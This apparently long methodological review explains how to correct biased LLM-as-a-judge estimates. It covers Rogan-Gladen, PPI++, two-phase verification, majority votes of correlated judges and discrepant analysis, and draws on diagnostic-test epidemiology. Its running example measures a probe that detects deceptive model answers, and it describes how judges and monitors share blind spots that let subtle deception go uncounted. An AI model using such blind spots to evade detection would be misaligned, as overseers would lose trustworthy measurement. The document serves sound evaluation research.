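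The researchers only have estimates of Se and Sp, so θ is uncertain too. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a confidence interval based on this approximate variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of transcripts with only a judge's label, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts in the calibration set. Suppose people label 200 of the 10,000 transcripts, chosen at random, and find 180 honest and 20 deceptive. The standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 6% to 14%. Running the judge on more transcripts would barely narrow this interval, since the first term contributes only 4% of the variance.

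Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly so that the interval works better in small samples. In their simulations, with 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration cases, the adjusted interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time. An interval computed from the judge's labels alone almost never did, except near the point where the two kinds of error cancel.

They also estimate how many human labels a team needs. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 labels 30% of a very large test set positive, about 200 calibration labels make the interval narrower than 0.1. This example is unusually favourable because such a judge would label 30% of cases positive even if none were. The corrected estimate is therefore exactly 0, and the lower half of the interval is cut off because a share can't be negative. If the same judge labelled half of the cases positive,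 the estimate would be 0.33 and 200 labels would give an interval about 0.21 wide. Narrowing it to 0.1 would take almost 900 labels. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, Lee and colleagues' intervals were between 0.18 and 0.27 wide.

If people are labelling transcripts anyway, the researchers could simply report the share that people call deceptive. Lee and colleagues calculate when the judge's corrected estimate is better than that. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both have to be above about 0.85, and just above that level the true share has to be close to a half. At 0.95, the true share can be anywhere between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini met the requirement on an easier benchmark.

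### Starting from the human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average error without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. Suppose people find deceptive answers in 16 of 200 randomly sampled transcripts. The judge labels 22 of the same 200 deceptive, including 14 of the 16, and labels 13.5% of the other 9,800 deceptive.

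On the 200 transcripts, the judge's share is 11% and the human share is 8%, so the judge is 3 percentage points too high. PPI subtracts this difference from the judge's share on the remaining transcripts, giving 13.5% − 3% = 10.5%.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human share and adjusts it:

estimate = human share in sample + λ × (judge's share elsewhere − judge's share in sample)

The judge labels 13.5% of the other transcripts deceptive but only 11% of the sample, which suggests that the sample happens to contain too few deceptive answers. The number λ determines how strongly to act on this hint. With λ = 0 we ignore the judge, and with λ = 1 we get ordinary PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the value that gives the smallest variance. With m human labels, it amounts to

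λ = n / (n + m) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

The second factor is the probability that a transcript labelled deceptive is actually deceptive, minus the same probability for a transcript labelled honest. This difference also determines how much a probe's AUROC shrinks. In this sample it is 14/22 + 176/178 − 1, or 0.63, so λ is 0.61 and the estimate is 8% + 0.61 × 2.5%, or 9.5%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives 11.0% from the same data.

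One sample can't show which method is best, but we can calculate how much each estimate would vary between samples. These are the approximate standard errors, in percentage points, with 200 human labels and the judge from the example:

| Method | 10% deceptive | 1% deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| PPI | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 1.4 | 0.7 |

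When deception is rare, Rogan-Gladen and PPI are much worse than ignoring the judge. The judge's false alarms then far outnumber the deceptive answers, and both methods have to estimate the number of false alarms from a small sample. PPI++ avoids the problem by choosing a small λ.

Chen and colleagues prove that the order of the last three rows holds generally. In large samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen, and for yes-or-no labels, no standard method that uses the same data is more precise than PPI++. In simulations with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were only 0.60, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

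They also compared the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, for three pairs of models with between 414 and 494 votes each. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and the calibration set was a random tenth of the votes. Over 1,000 random draws, the 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. The share being estimated must lie between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.96 wide is almost uninformative.

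But the judges were so poor (J was between 0.14 and 0.46) that they probably didn't help PPI++ either. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would alone give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Even with unlimited judge labels, there is a ceiling on what a correction can gain. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no labels and randomly chosen human labels, no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than

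1 / (1 − ρ²)

human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.56, so 200 human labels combined with the judge are worth at most about 450 without it. If only 1% of the answers are deceptive, ρ² falls to 0.13, and the 200 labels are worth at most 230.

Their best-known result is that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels. In the deception example, this condition compares the share of transcripts the judge gets wrong with the share in which the model deceives. At 1% deception, the judge errs on about 5% of transcripts, so the limit of two applies. At 10%, it errs on 5.5%, which is less than the share of deceptive transcripts, so it can more than double the labels' value. If a judge makes only ε times as many errors as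 the model, the limit rises to 2/ε.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for many pairs of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no labels, the gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the probability a judge gave to each answer raised the gain, but it was still below two when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated.

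A high rate of agreement with people doesn't guarantee any gain. Suppose 1% of answers are deceptive and a judge labels a random 1% deceptive without reading them. It agrees with the truth on about 98% of answers and gets the overall rate right, but its labels contain no information about which answers are deceptive, so ρ is 0.

The limit of two does not rule out larger savings when the judge's task is easier than the model's, such as checking a report against an action log. A team can also train a specialised judge, or choose which transcripts to label instead of sampling all of them at the same rate. But when Dorner and colleagues sampled separately from different groups of cases, using the judge still rarely saved more than half of the labels in evaluations of strong models.

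### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

A small calibration set can make a judge look much better or worse than it is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, by Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, tries to reduce this risk by ruling out implausible error rates. The method uses *maximum likelihood*, choosing the values of θ, Se and Sp that make the observed human and judge labels most probable. Without limits on the error rates, it is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

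Shen and colleagues let the judge's sensitivity (Se) and false-alarm rate vary only within ranges based on the human labels. By default, each range is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true rate if every value was equally likely beforehand. For example, if the judge catches 14 of the 16 deceptive answers in a sample, its sensitivity must be between about 0.73 and 0.93. The range narrows as people label more transcripts.

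The true rate will sometimes lie outside the range, which biases the estimate, but the estimate varies less from sample to sample. Shen and colleagues estimated the error rate of a classifier of toxic comments and the share of unsafe answers from a chatbot. The restrictions reduced the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, by up to about 9%. If this error is inversely proportional to the number of human labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. The stratified version, which groups the cases by the judge's confidence, reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% when human labels were scarce.

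If the bounds are fixed and wrong, collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias, and the unrestricted method eventually does better. A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate produces (1 − θ)/θ times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity, where θ is the share of answers that are deceptive. That is 9 times as much when 10% of answers are deceptive and 99 times as much when 1% are. Anyone who borrows the bounds from an earlier study therefore needs to be most careful about the false-alarm rate.

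### Reusing one calibration set

PPI and PPI++ work because the human-labelled transcripts are a random sample of the ones under evaluation. Suppose the researchers instead reuse an old calibration set in which half of the answers are deceptive, perhaps one built to study the judge's mistakes. The judge labels only 47.5% of that set deceptive, which is 2.5 points too low. PPI would add 2.5 points to the judge's 13.5% for the new transcripts and estimate 16%, although the true share is 10%. PPI++ would estimate about 21% if the researchers also took λ from the old set.

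The Rogan-Gladen estimator would still give 10%, since it uses only Se and Sp from the old set. Lee and colleagues show that this holds for any change in the true share, as long as the judge's chance of error depends only on whether a case is truly positive. This is their main reason for preferring Rogan-Gladen despite its higher variance. Under that condition, a team could label one calibration set and reuse it for every new model.

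*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what happens when a judge's errors also depend on which model wrote the answer. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A judge read the question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key served as the human labels. A third of the questions formed the calibration set, and the rest formed the test set.

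The table gives the estimated accuracy of Gemma minus that of Qwen, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
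| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model, twice the labels | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model, same number of labels as Qwen only | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |

In biology, Gemma was the more accurate model, but the shared calibration put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that firmly excluded the truth. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With shared error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula for a difference simplifies to

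difference = (judge's share for Gemma − judge's share for Qwen) / J

Qwen's J was 0.382, so the corrected difference was −0.127 / 0.382, or about −0.33. The difference already had the wrong sign, and the correction made it 2.6 times as large.

Calibrating on each model separately removed the false confidence, but made the interval too wide to be useful. The variance of a Rogan-Gladen estimate grows as 1/J². This factor is 1.4 for the judge in the transcript example, but 113 for Mistral Large on Gemma's biology answers, where J was 0.094. The interval for Gemma's own accuracy ran from 0 to 1. When two models share a calibration set, uncertainty about J adds a term that grows as 1/J⁴ to the variance of the estimated difference between them.

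In biology, PPI++'s estimate had the right direction, but its interval was also entirely above the true difference. The miss may be partly bad luck, because the biology results depend on a single random split of 717 questions. The pattern was much the same with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, but this isn't an independent check because the calibration questions were the same.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the two values differ. In biology, the check clearly showed a difference. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared calibration still produced a confident answer in the wrong direction. So finding no clear difference in the judge's error rates doesn't make it safe to assume they are equal. The check also requires human labels for every model, so using a shared set then saves little labeling.

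Both papers are right about the mathematics, but they disagree about how safe it is to assume that a judge's error rates stay the same. The evidence favours caution. Error rates also shift when the mix of easy and hard cases changes, even if the model stays the same. The judge in the transcript example has a much higher J than Mistral Large had in biology, so it would tolerate larger shifts, but they would still matter for a rare behaviour. If its specificity on a new model's answers were 0.93 instead of 0.95, a reused calibration set would give an estimate of 12% when the true rate was 10%. Labelling a random sample of each model's answers and using PPI++ is a safer way to compare models.

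### Estimating how accurate the method is

None of these estimates of θ gives the probe's sensitivity. To measure that, people have to label transcripts in a way that shows what the probe misses.

Studies often check the cases that an automatic judge has flagged. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tests AI agents that operate computers. It had three annotators vote on whether flagged runs were really harmful, and it calls the share they confirmed the "True Positive Rate". That term normally means sensitivity, but a sample of flagged runs gives the PPV. The annotators also checked a sample of runs that the judge had called harmless, which gives the NPV rather than the specificity.

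Confusing PPV and NPV with sensitivity and specificity can make a corrected estimate less accurate than the uncorrected one. In the transcript example, putting the judge's PPV (0.667) and NPV (0.988) into the Rogan-Gladen formula in place of its sensitivity and specificity gives a deception rate of 19%, further from the true 10% than the uncorrected 13.5%. PPV and NPV give the correct rate when each group is weighted by its size. The judge labels 13.5% of transcripts deceptive, and 66.7% of those are deceptive. It labels the other 86.5% honest, and about 1.2% of those are deceptive. The deceptive transcripts in the two groups add up to 10% of the total.

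The same idea works for the probe if we group all the cases by both the probe's flag and the judge's label. People then label a random sample from each group, and each labelled case counts for as many cases as it represents. Epidemiologists call this design *two-phase verification*. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction of this kind in 1983 for medical studies in which only some patients received the definitive test.

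Take the version of the example in which the probe and the judge share errors at half the maximum covariance. People label 100 transcripts from each of the four groups, with these results:

| Group | Transcripts | Deceptive in sample of 100 | Estimated deceptive in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1,091 | 78 | 851 |
| Only the probe positive | 259 | 17 | 44 |
| Only the judge positive | 259 | 17 | 44 |
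| Both negative | 8,391 | 1 | 84 |

The probe flags an estimated 851 + 44 of the 1,023 deceptive answers, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.87, compared with a true sensitivity of 0.90. Its sensitivity appeared to be 0.81 when measured against the judge's labels alone, and the classical accuracy correction gave an impossible 1.20. Two-phase verification works even if the probe's errors are related to the judge's, because people determine the true status within each group, but they must choose the transcripts in each group at random.

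The last row of the table causes most of the uncertainty. The 8,391 transcripts that both tests call negative contain 55 deceptive answers, or about one in 150. A sample of 100 of these transcripts will contain no deceptive answers about 52% of the time, one about 34% of the time and two about 11% of the time. Each one that people find counts as 84 in the estimate. If they find none, the estimated sensitivity is 0.95, and if they find two, it is 0.81. Because the estimated number of deceptive answers in this row can only be a multiple of 84, it will always be above or below the true number, 55.

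Finding no deceptive answers in the sample is also weak evidence that the group contains none. If 3% of the group, or about 250 answers, were deceptive, a sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. With that many deceptive answers in the group, the probe's sensitivity would be about 0.75. Specificity is much easier to estimate. It is about 0.95 whether people find zero, one or two deceptive answers in the sample, because a hundred or so transcripts make little difference to a total of 9,000 honest ones.

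Labelling the same number from each group is therefore wasteful. With 400 human labels in total, the approximate standard error of the estimated sensitivity depends on how people choose the transcripts:

| How people choose 400 transcripts | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 from each group | 0.062 |
| At random, ignoring the groups | 0.047 |
| At random, then weighted by group size | 0.044 |
| 324 both negative, 47 only judge positive, 24 both positive, 5 only probe positive | 0.038 |

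The last row is the best division for this example, and is about as precise as an ordinary random sample of 640 transcripts. Researchers wouldn't know the best division in advance, but they could label a small pilot sample and then use most of the remaining labels on the group where both tests are negative. Checking only the transcripts on which the probe and the judge disagree would take less work, but it wouldn't find the 55 shared misses.

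Even with a good division, rare missed cases require many human labels. In the example, people would have to label about 1,400 transcripts to reduce the standard error to 0.02. If 1% of answers were deceptive and everything else stayed the same, they would have to read about 1,700 transcripts from the last group to expect to find one deceptive answer.

The probe's score can help decide which transcripts people label. If the score is informative, then among the transcripts that are negative on both tests, those just below the probe's threshold are more likely to be deceptive than those far below it. People can label a larger share of the transcripts near the threshold, as long as they still sample some of those far below it. Each labelled transcript then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. Chen and colleagues propose a similar weighting for estimating prevalence when a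 judge's error rates vary from case to case.

### Errors in the human labels

All of these methods treat the human label as correct, but human labels often contain errors. In 1993, the epidemiologist Sholom Wacholder and colleagues used the term "alloyed gold standard" for a trusted measurement that has this problem.

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 human annotations that described how research papers had collected their data. The annotations had already passed quality control, but 26% were wrong, often because the annotators had overlooked small details. The recheck relied partly on the output of GPT-4.1 mini, so the 26% figure also depends partly on a model's judgment.

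Errors in human labels may also follow a pattern. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied ratings of classroom teaching, for which even experts' labels were very unreliable. Some models performed better than the human raters by standard measures. But after accounting for the unreliable labels, the study found that both models and humans had racial biases, and that the models had learned spurious correlations. More labels of the same kind wouldn't have exposed these biases.

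The votes on Chatbot Arena, which both Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues treat as the truth, also vary in quality. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) found that if 10% of votes came from careless or malicious users, models could move by up to five places in the ranking. The two comparisons of correction methods still show how well each method recovers the share of votes, but that share may not reflect which answers were better.

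Even a very low human error rate matters in two-phase verification. Suppose people recognise every deceptive answer but also call 1% of honest answers deceptive. In the last group, this adds about 83 false positives to the 55 answers that really are deceptive. The probe's estimated sensitivity then falls from 0.90 to 0.83, even with unlimited labels. People will label only a few answers in this group as deceptive, so having several others check each one takes little extra work.

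Checking the positives doesn't recover deceptive answers that the first reader missed. If the 55 deceptive answers that both the probe and the judge miss are subtle enough to mislead people as well, nobody will find them, and the probe's estimated sensitivity will be 0.95. A larger sample would only make the researchers more confident in that figure. To find these answers, the readers need more time to check the model's claims, or information that the judge didn't have, such as a record of the model's actions.

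## Combining judges and rechecking disagreements

Careful human labels are expensive, so many researchers try to use few or none. They may combine several judges' verdicts into one reference label, or have people read only the transcripts on which the probe and the judge disagree. Medical researchers have used both shortcuts for decades, but both miss mistakes that the combined judges, or the probe and the judge, share.

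### Fixed rules, votes and expert panels

A *composite reference standard* combines the results of several tests using a rule fixed in advance. The rule might count a patient as infected if either a culture or a PCR test is positive. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes this from a *panel diagnosis*, in which experts look at all the relevant information about a patient and decide without a fixed rule. With language-model judges, the usual rule is a majority vote.

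The choice of rule makes a big difference. Suppose three judges each have the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 from the transcript example, and that their errors are unrelated to each other's and to the probe's:

| Rule for a "deceptive" label | Sensitivity | Specificity | Probe's apparent sensitivity | Probe's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.617 | 0.940 |
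| Any of the three | 0.999 | 0.857 | 0.422 | 0.950 |
| At least two of the three | 0.972 | 0.993 | 0.847 | 0.947 |
| All three | 0.729 | 0.9999 | 0.899 | 0.925 |

Under the "any positive" rule, a deceptive answer is labeled honest only if all three judges miss it, which happens for one deceptive answer in a thousand. But an honest answer is labeled correctly only if all three judges get it right, so specificity falls to 0.95³, or 0.857. Since 90% of the answers are honest, the rule adds more false alarms than correct detections, and the probe looks worse than it did against a single judge.

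The rule makes more sense for tests that miss many cases but rarely give false positives, such as blood culture for typhoid. Most of the typhoid composites that Storey and colleagues reviewed used it, though no two studies used the same composite. In their constructed example, a patient counts as having typhoid if they have a fever and test positive on either culture or a second, hypothetical test with 85% sensitivity and specificity. The composite has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 88%, compared with 50% and 100% for culture, so it finds many more infections but also gives some false positives.

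A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90% then gets these results:

| Reference | Unrelated errors | Errors correlated with culture's (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 80.0% / 82.2% | 96.0% / 84.0% |
| Composite | 52.5% / 85.2% | 53.2% / 85.4% |

The composite almost removes the effect of errors the new test shares with culture, and it brings the specificity estimate a little closer to the truth. But it underestimates sensitivity by 27 points, whereas culture alone overestimates it by at most 16, because about 39% of the composite's positives are patients without typhoid. Both of the composite's estimates come within five points of the truth when the new test's errors have a correlation of 0.7 with the second test's, because these shared errors happen to offset the composite's false positives. Storey and colleagues note that at 5% prevalence, culture alone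 gives nearly correct figures if the errors are unrelated, so a composite is unnecessary.

The fever requirement doesn't help either. In the example, 80% of patients have a fever whether or not they have typhoid, so fever has a Youden's J of 0. Requiring it discards a random fifth of the composite's positives, both true and false. Without it, the new test's apparent sensitivity would still be 52.5%, but its apparent specificity would be 88.5%.

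Expert panels can weigh evidence that no simple rule captures, but their work may be hard for other researchers to replicate. Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 studies that used expert panels, more than a third of them on psychiatric disorders. Of the 63 studies that gave the panel's size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three. Key information about how the panel worked was incomplete in 83% of the 81 studies.

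### Nine judges and about two votes

Language-model judges make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

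The study converts the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of *effective votes*:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges are worth nine independent votes if φ is 0 and only one if φ is 1. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the panel of nine was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

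Kohli also simulated a panel of judges that voted independently of one another. Each simulated judge had the same error rates as a real judge, estimated separately for items on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed and mostly disagreed.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
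| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The real panel fell short of the independent one by 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 percentage points. It was also no better than its best member, except for a negligible lead on MNLI. This comparison slightly favors the best judge, because identifying it required the human labels, but its 6.5-point lead over the panel on SNLI is too large to be only luck.

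All nine judges gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges had made errors independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. If people split 55 to 45 and all nine judges side with the 45, the judges appear to have made the same mistake. But even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel provided only 2.67 effective votes. Differences in difficulty also produce some correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06, or about six effective votes. Difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, can therefore explain the drop from nine votes to six, but not the further drop to about two.

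Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, versus an average of 0.39 for other pairs, and the pair with the most correlated errors was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven developers was worth 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering lowered the full panel's value from 2.18 votes to 1.94. More complex ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent panel, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another.

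These are short classification tasks, and the correlation could be higher or lower for judges that check long transcripts for deception. The calculation is easy to repeat for those judges if people have labelled some of the transcripts.

### Why shared mistakes survive a vote

A majority vote removes mistakes that fewer than half of the judges make on the same transcript. Take the earlier example, in which 270 of the 9,000 honest transcripts are harmless role-play. Suppose every judge flags all 270 as deceptive, along with its own random 180 of the other honest transcripts. One judge then mislabels 450 honest transcripts, a vote of three mislabels about 281, and a vote of nine mislabels 270. If all 450 of each judge's false alarms were random, the vote of nine would mislabel fewer than one.

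The remaining mistakes all follow the same pattern, so they favour any probe with the same weakness. Suppose two probes each have a true sensitivity of 0.90 and a true specificity of 0.95. The first flags all role-play, and its other errors are unrelated to the judges'. Measured against the vote of nine, it has an apparent sensitivity of 0.92 and an apparent specificity of 0.98. The second probe's errors are all unrelated to the judges', and its apparent sensitivity is only 0.72, because most of the role-play transcripts that it correctly does not flag are counted as misses.

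Having one model vote several times, as Zhang and colleagues did with their deception judge, helps even less. It removes mistakes caused by randomness in the model's answers, but a model that misunderstands role-play will probably do so on every vote.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

*Discrepant analysis* adds a more trusted check, but only where the method and the reference disagree. In the transcript example, people would read the answers that only the probe or only the judge classified as deceptive, correct any wrong labels, and recalculate the probe's accuracy. They would keep the existing labels where the probe and the judge agree.

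Suppose the human readers never make a mistake. If the errors of the probe and the judge are unrelated, the two disagree on 1,035 transcripts. Of the 517.5 that only the probe flagged, 90 are deceptive, and these now count as correct detections. Of the 517.5 that only the judge flagged, 427.5 are honest and no longer count as misses. The probe's measured sensitivity becomes

(832.5 + 90) / (832.5 + 90 + 90) = 0.911

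The result is very close to the true 0.90. With shared errors at half the maximum covariance, the procedure works less well:

| | Unrelated errors | Half the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts people read | 1,035 | about 518 |
| Sensitivity before rechecking | 0.617 | 0.808 |
| Sensitivity after rechecking | 0.911 | 0.962 |
| Specificity before rechecking | 0.940 | 0.970 |
| Specificity after rechecking | 0.952 | 0.976 |

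Nobody rechecks the 236 honest answers that both the probe and the judge flagged, or the 55 deceptive answers that both missed, because the two agree on them. These errors all count as successes for the probe. The more errors the two share, the fewer disagreements there are to check and the more accurate the probe appears, to the point of appearing perfect if their errors are identical.

Rare behaviours make the problem worse. If the degree of sharing stayed the same but only 1% of answers were deceptive, the probe's sensitivity after rechecking would be 0.987, and about three quarters of its supposed detections would be honest answers.

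Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that discrepant analysis always pushes the scores upwards. If the human reader sides with the probe, an apparent error becomes a success, and if the reader sides with the judge, the error stands. Agreements aren't rechecked, so an apparent success can never become an error. The new score may still be closer to the truth, as it is for sensitivity in both columns of the table, but this isn't guaranteed. The weaker probe from the earlier example catches only 60% of deceptive answers, and its apparent sensitivity was already nearly correct, but rechecking the disagreements would raise it to 0.72.

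Li and colleagues were similarly selective in checking their feature explainer, rereading only outputs that the judge had scored 0. If they had used this check to recalculate the explainer's score, the score could only have gone up.

### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Discrepant analysis became common when laboratories began to detect chlamydia by amplifying its genetic material. Evaluators retested samples that were positive on the new test but negative on culture, so that infections culture had missed would not be counted as false positives. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that this made the new test's sensitivity and specificity look too high, even when the retest was perfect.

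*Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) partly defended rechecking. It found that, under realistic conditions for chlamydia testing, the bias in specificity was small and generally less than the bias from using culture alone. The accuracy of the sensitivity estimate, however, depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly lower.

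The transcript example helps explain both findings. Suppose the errors are unrelated and people recheck only the answers that the probe flagged and the judge didn't. The probe's measured specificity is then 0.950, which is correct. But its measured sensitivity rises only from 0.617 to 0.641, because the 427.5 honest answers that only the judge flagged still count as misses. Culture produces few such false positives, which made the defence plausible for chlamydia. A language-model judge may produce hundreds, so one-sided rechecking is a poor way to check a probe.

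Hadgu's later article *Discrepant analysis* rejected the defence. It used a typical published example to argue that the overestimation could be large enough to matter clinically. It also called the method "unscientific", because a new test should not help decide who is truly infected.

The FDA largely agreed with the critics. Its 2003 draft guidance says that there seems to be no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a perfect resolver. The FDA accepted that resolving them can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. That last restriction seems too strict for overall accuracy, because wherever two yes-or-no tests agree, they are both right or both wrong. If the probe were right on 700 of the 1,035 disagreements and the judge on 335, the probe would be right on 365 more transcripts in total, a lead of 3.65 percentage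 points, though the accuracy of each would still be unknown.

Researchers still use discrepant analysis, partly because it is cheap. *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test* (Harding-Esch, Cousins and colleagues, 2018) compared a rapid test with the clinics' routine test on samples from 709 women. The two tests disagreed on 25 samples, and a third test settled those. The rapid test's sensitivity was 88.2% (45 of 51 infections) when judged against the routine test alone, and 96.1% (49 of 51) after the third test. Harding-Esch and colleagues acknowledge the bias, explain that time and money were short, and say that three independent reference tests would have been better.

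### When the method helps to set its own label

One study of a rapid test defined the true status as the majority result of three tests, including the rapid test itself. This creates *incorporation bias*, a distortion that occurs when a method's output influences the label it is scored against.

A two-out-of-three vote that includes the method being evaluated gives the same labels as discrepant analysis. When the probe and the judge agree, they already have a majority, so the third reader decides the label only when they disagree. Adding a probe to a panel of two judges therefore biases the probe's score upward, just as discrepant analysis does. The FDA accepts rules that combine several reference tests only if they don't use the new test's result, even to decide whether to order a further test.

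*Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests* (Van Der Pol, Chernesky and colleagues, 2022) compared three tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea without using any test's own result to judge it. The study judged each test against the other two and a fourth. A sample counted as positive if at least two of those three tests were positive, and as negative if at least two were negative. This method doesn't remove shared errors. All four tests look for genetic material in portions of the same pooled sample, so a badly taken swab could make them all wrong.

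Incorporation can also happen through a human annotator, who may see the probe's score next to the transcript and trust it when the case is unclear. Suppose annotators copy the probe's flag on a random 20% of transcripts and label the rest correctly. The probe's apparent sensitivity is then 0.925 instead of 0.90, and its apparent specificity is 0.960 instead of 0.95. If only 1% of answers are deceptive, its apparent sensitivity is 0.96.

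Features raise the same difficulty. Someone who labels texts for the concept "cooking recipes" has to know the concept, but doesn't need to see where the feature is active. If the interface highlights the active words, they may label a restaurant review as a recipe because it activates the feature. A person who reads an explainer's description before writing a reference description for the same feature will probably write something similar.

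Medical panels often see the result of the test under evaluation, which can influence their diagnoses. Of the 53 studies in Bertens and colleagues' review that said whether they withheld any results from the experts, only 23 withheld that test's result, and 21 withheld nothing. In two studies, the panel made one diagnosis without the new test's result and a second with it. Annotators could similarly label examples before and after seeing a probe's score. The first labels would serve as the reference, and comparing them with the second would show how much the score changes the annotators' labels.

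### Rechecking some of the agreements

The remedy for discrepant analysis is to also recheck a random share of the agreements and weight each recheck by the number of cases it represents, as in two-phase verification. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with 3,000 invented specimens. The new test and the reference are both positive on 1,800 and both negative on 400. Only the new test is positive on 600, and only the reference is positive on 200. A perfect resolver then tests 200 specimens from each of the four groups.

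Of the specimens that only the new test called positive, 40% are truly positive, compared with 15% of those that only the reference test called positive. Rechecking only these two groups would give an estimated sensitivity of 98.6% for the new test. But 5% of the specimens that both tests called positive are negative, and 15% of those that both called negative are positive. Accounting for these errors lowers the estimate to 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. The 800 resolver tests provide as much information about sensitivity as roughly 1,450 would on randomly chosen specimens.

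Rechecking only a sample saves less work when missed cases are rare, as they are among the transcripts that both the probe and the judge label as honest. The FDA warns that the required sample can be so large that using the perfect standard on everything from the start would be simpler.

Researchers who can check only the disagreements can still report what they find without changing the scores. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, which assesses a test for infected joints, describes the results of further tests on the disputed samples but leaves the original accuracy figures unchanged. Researchers evaluating a probe might learn from the disagreements that the judge often mislabels role-play, and could then look for role-play among the transcripts where the probe and the judge agree.

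Mixing agreements with disagreements also helps keep the readers impartial. If readers receive only disputed transcripts and learn the judge's verdict, they can infer the probe's. In a mixed batch with both verdicts hidden, they have to decide from the transcript itself.

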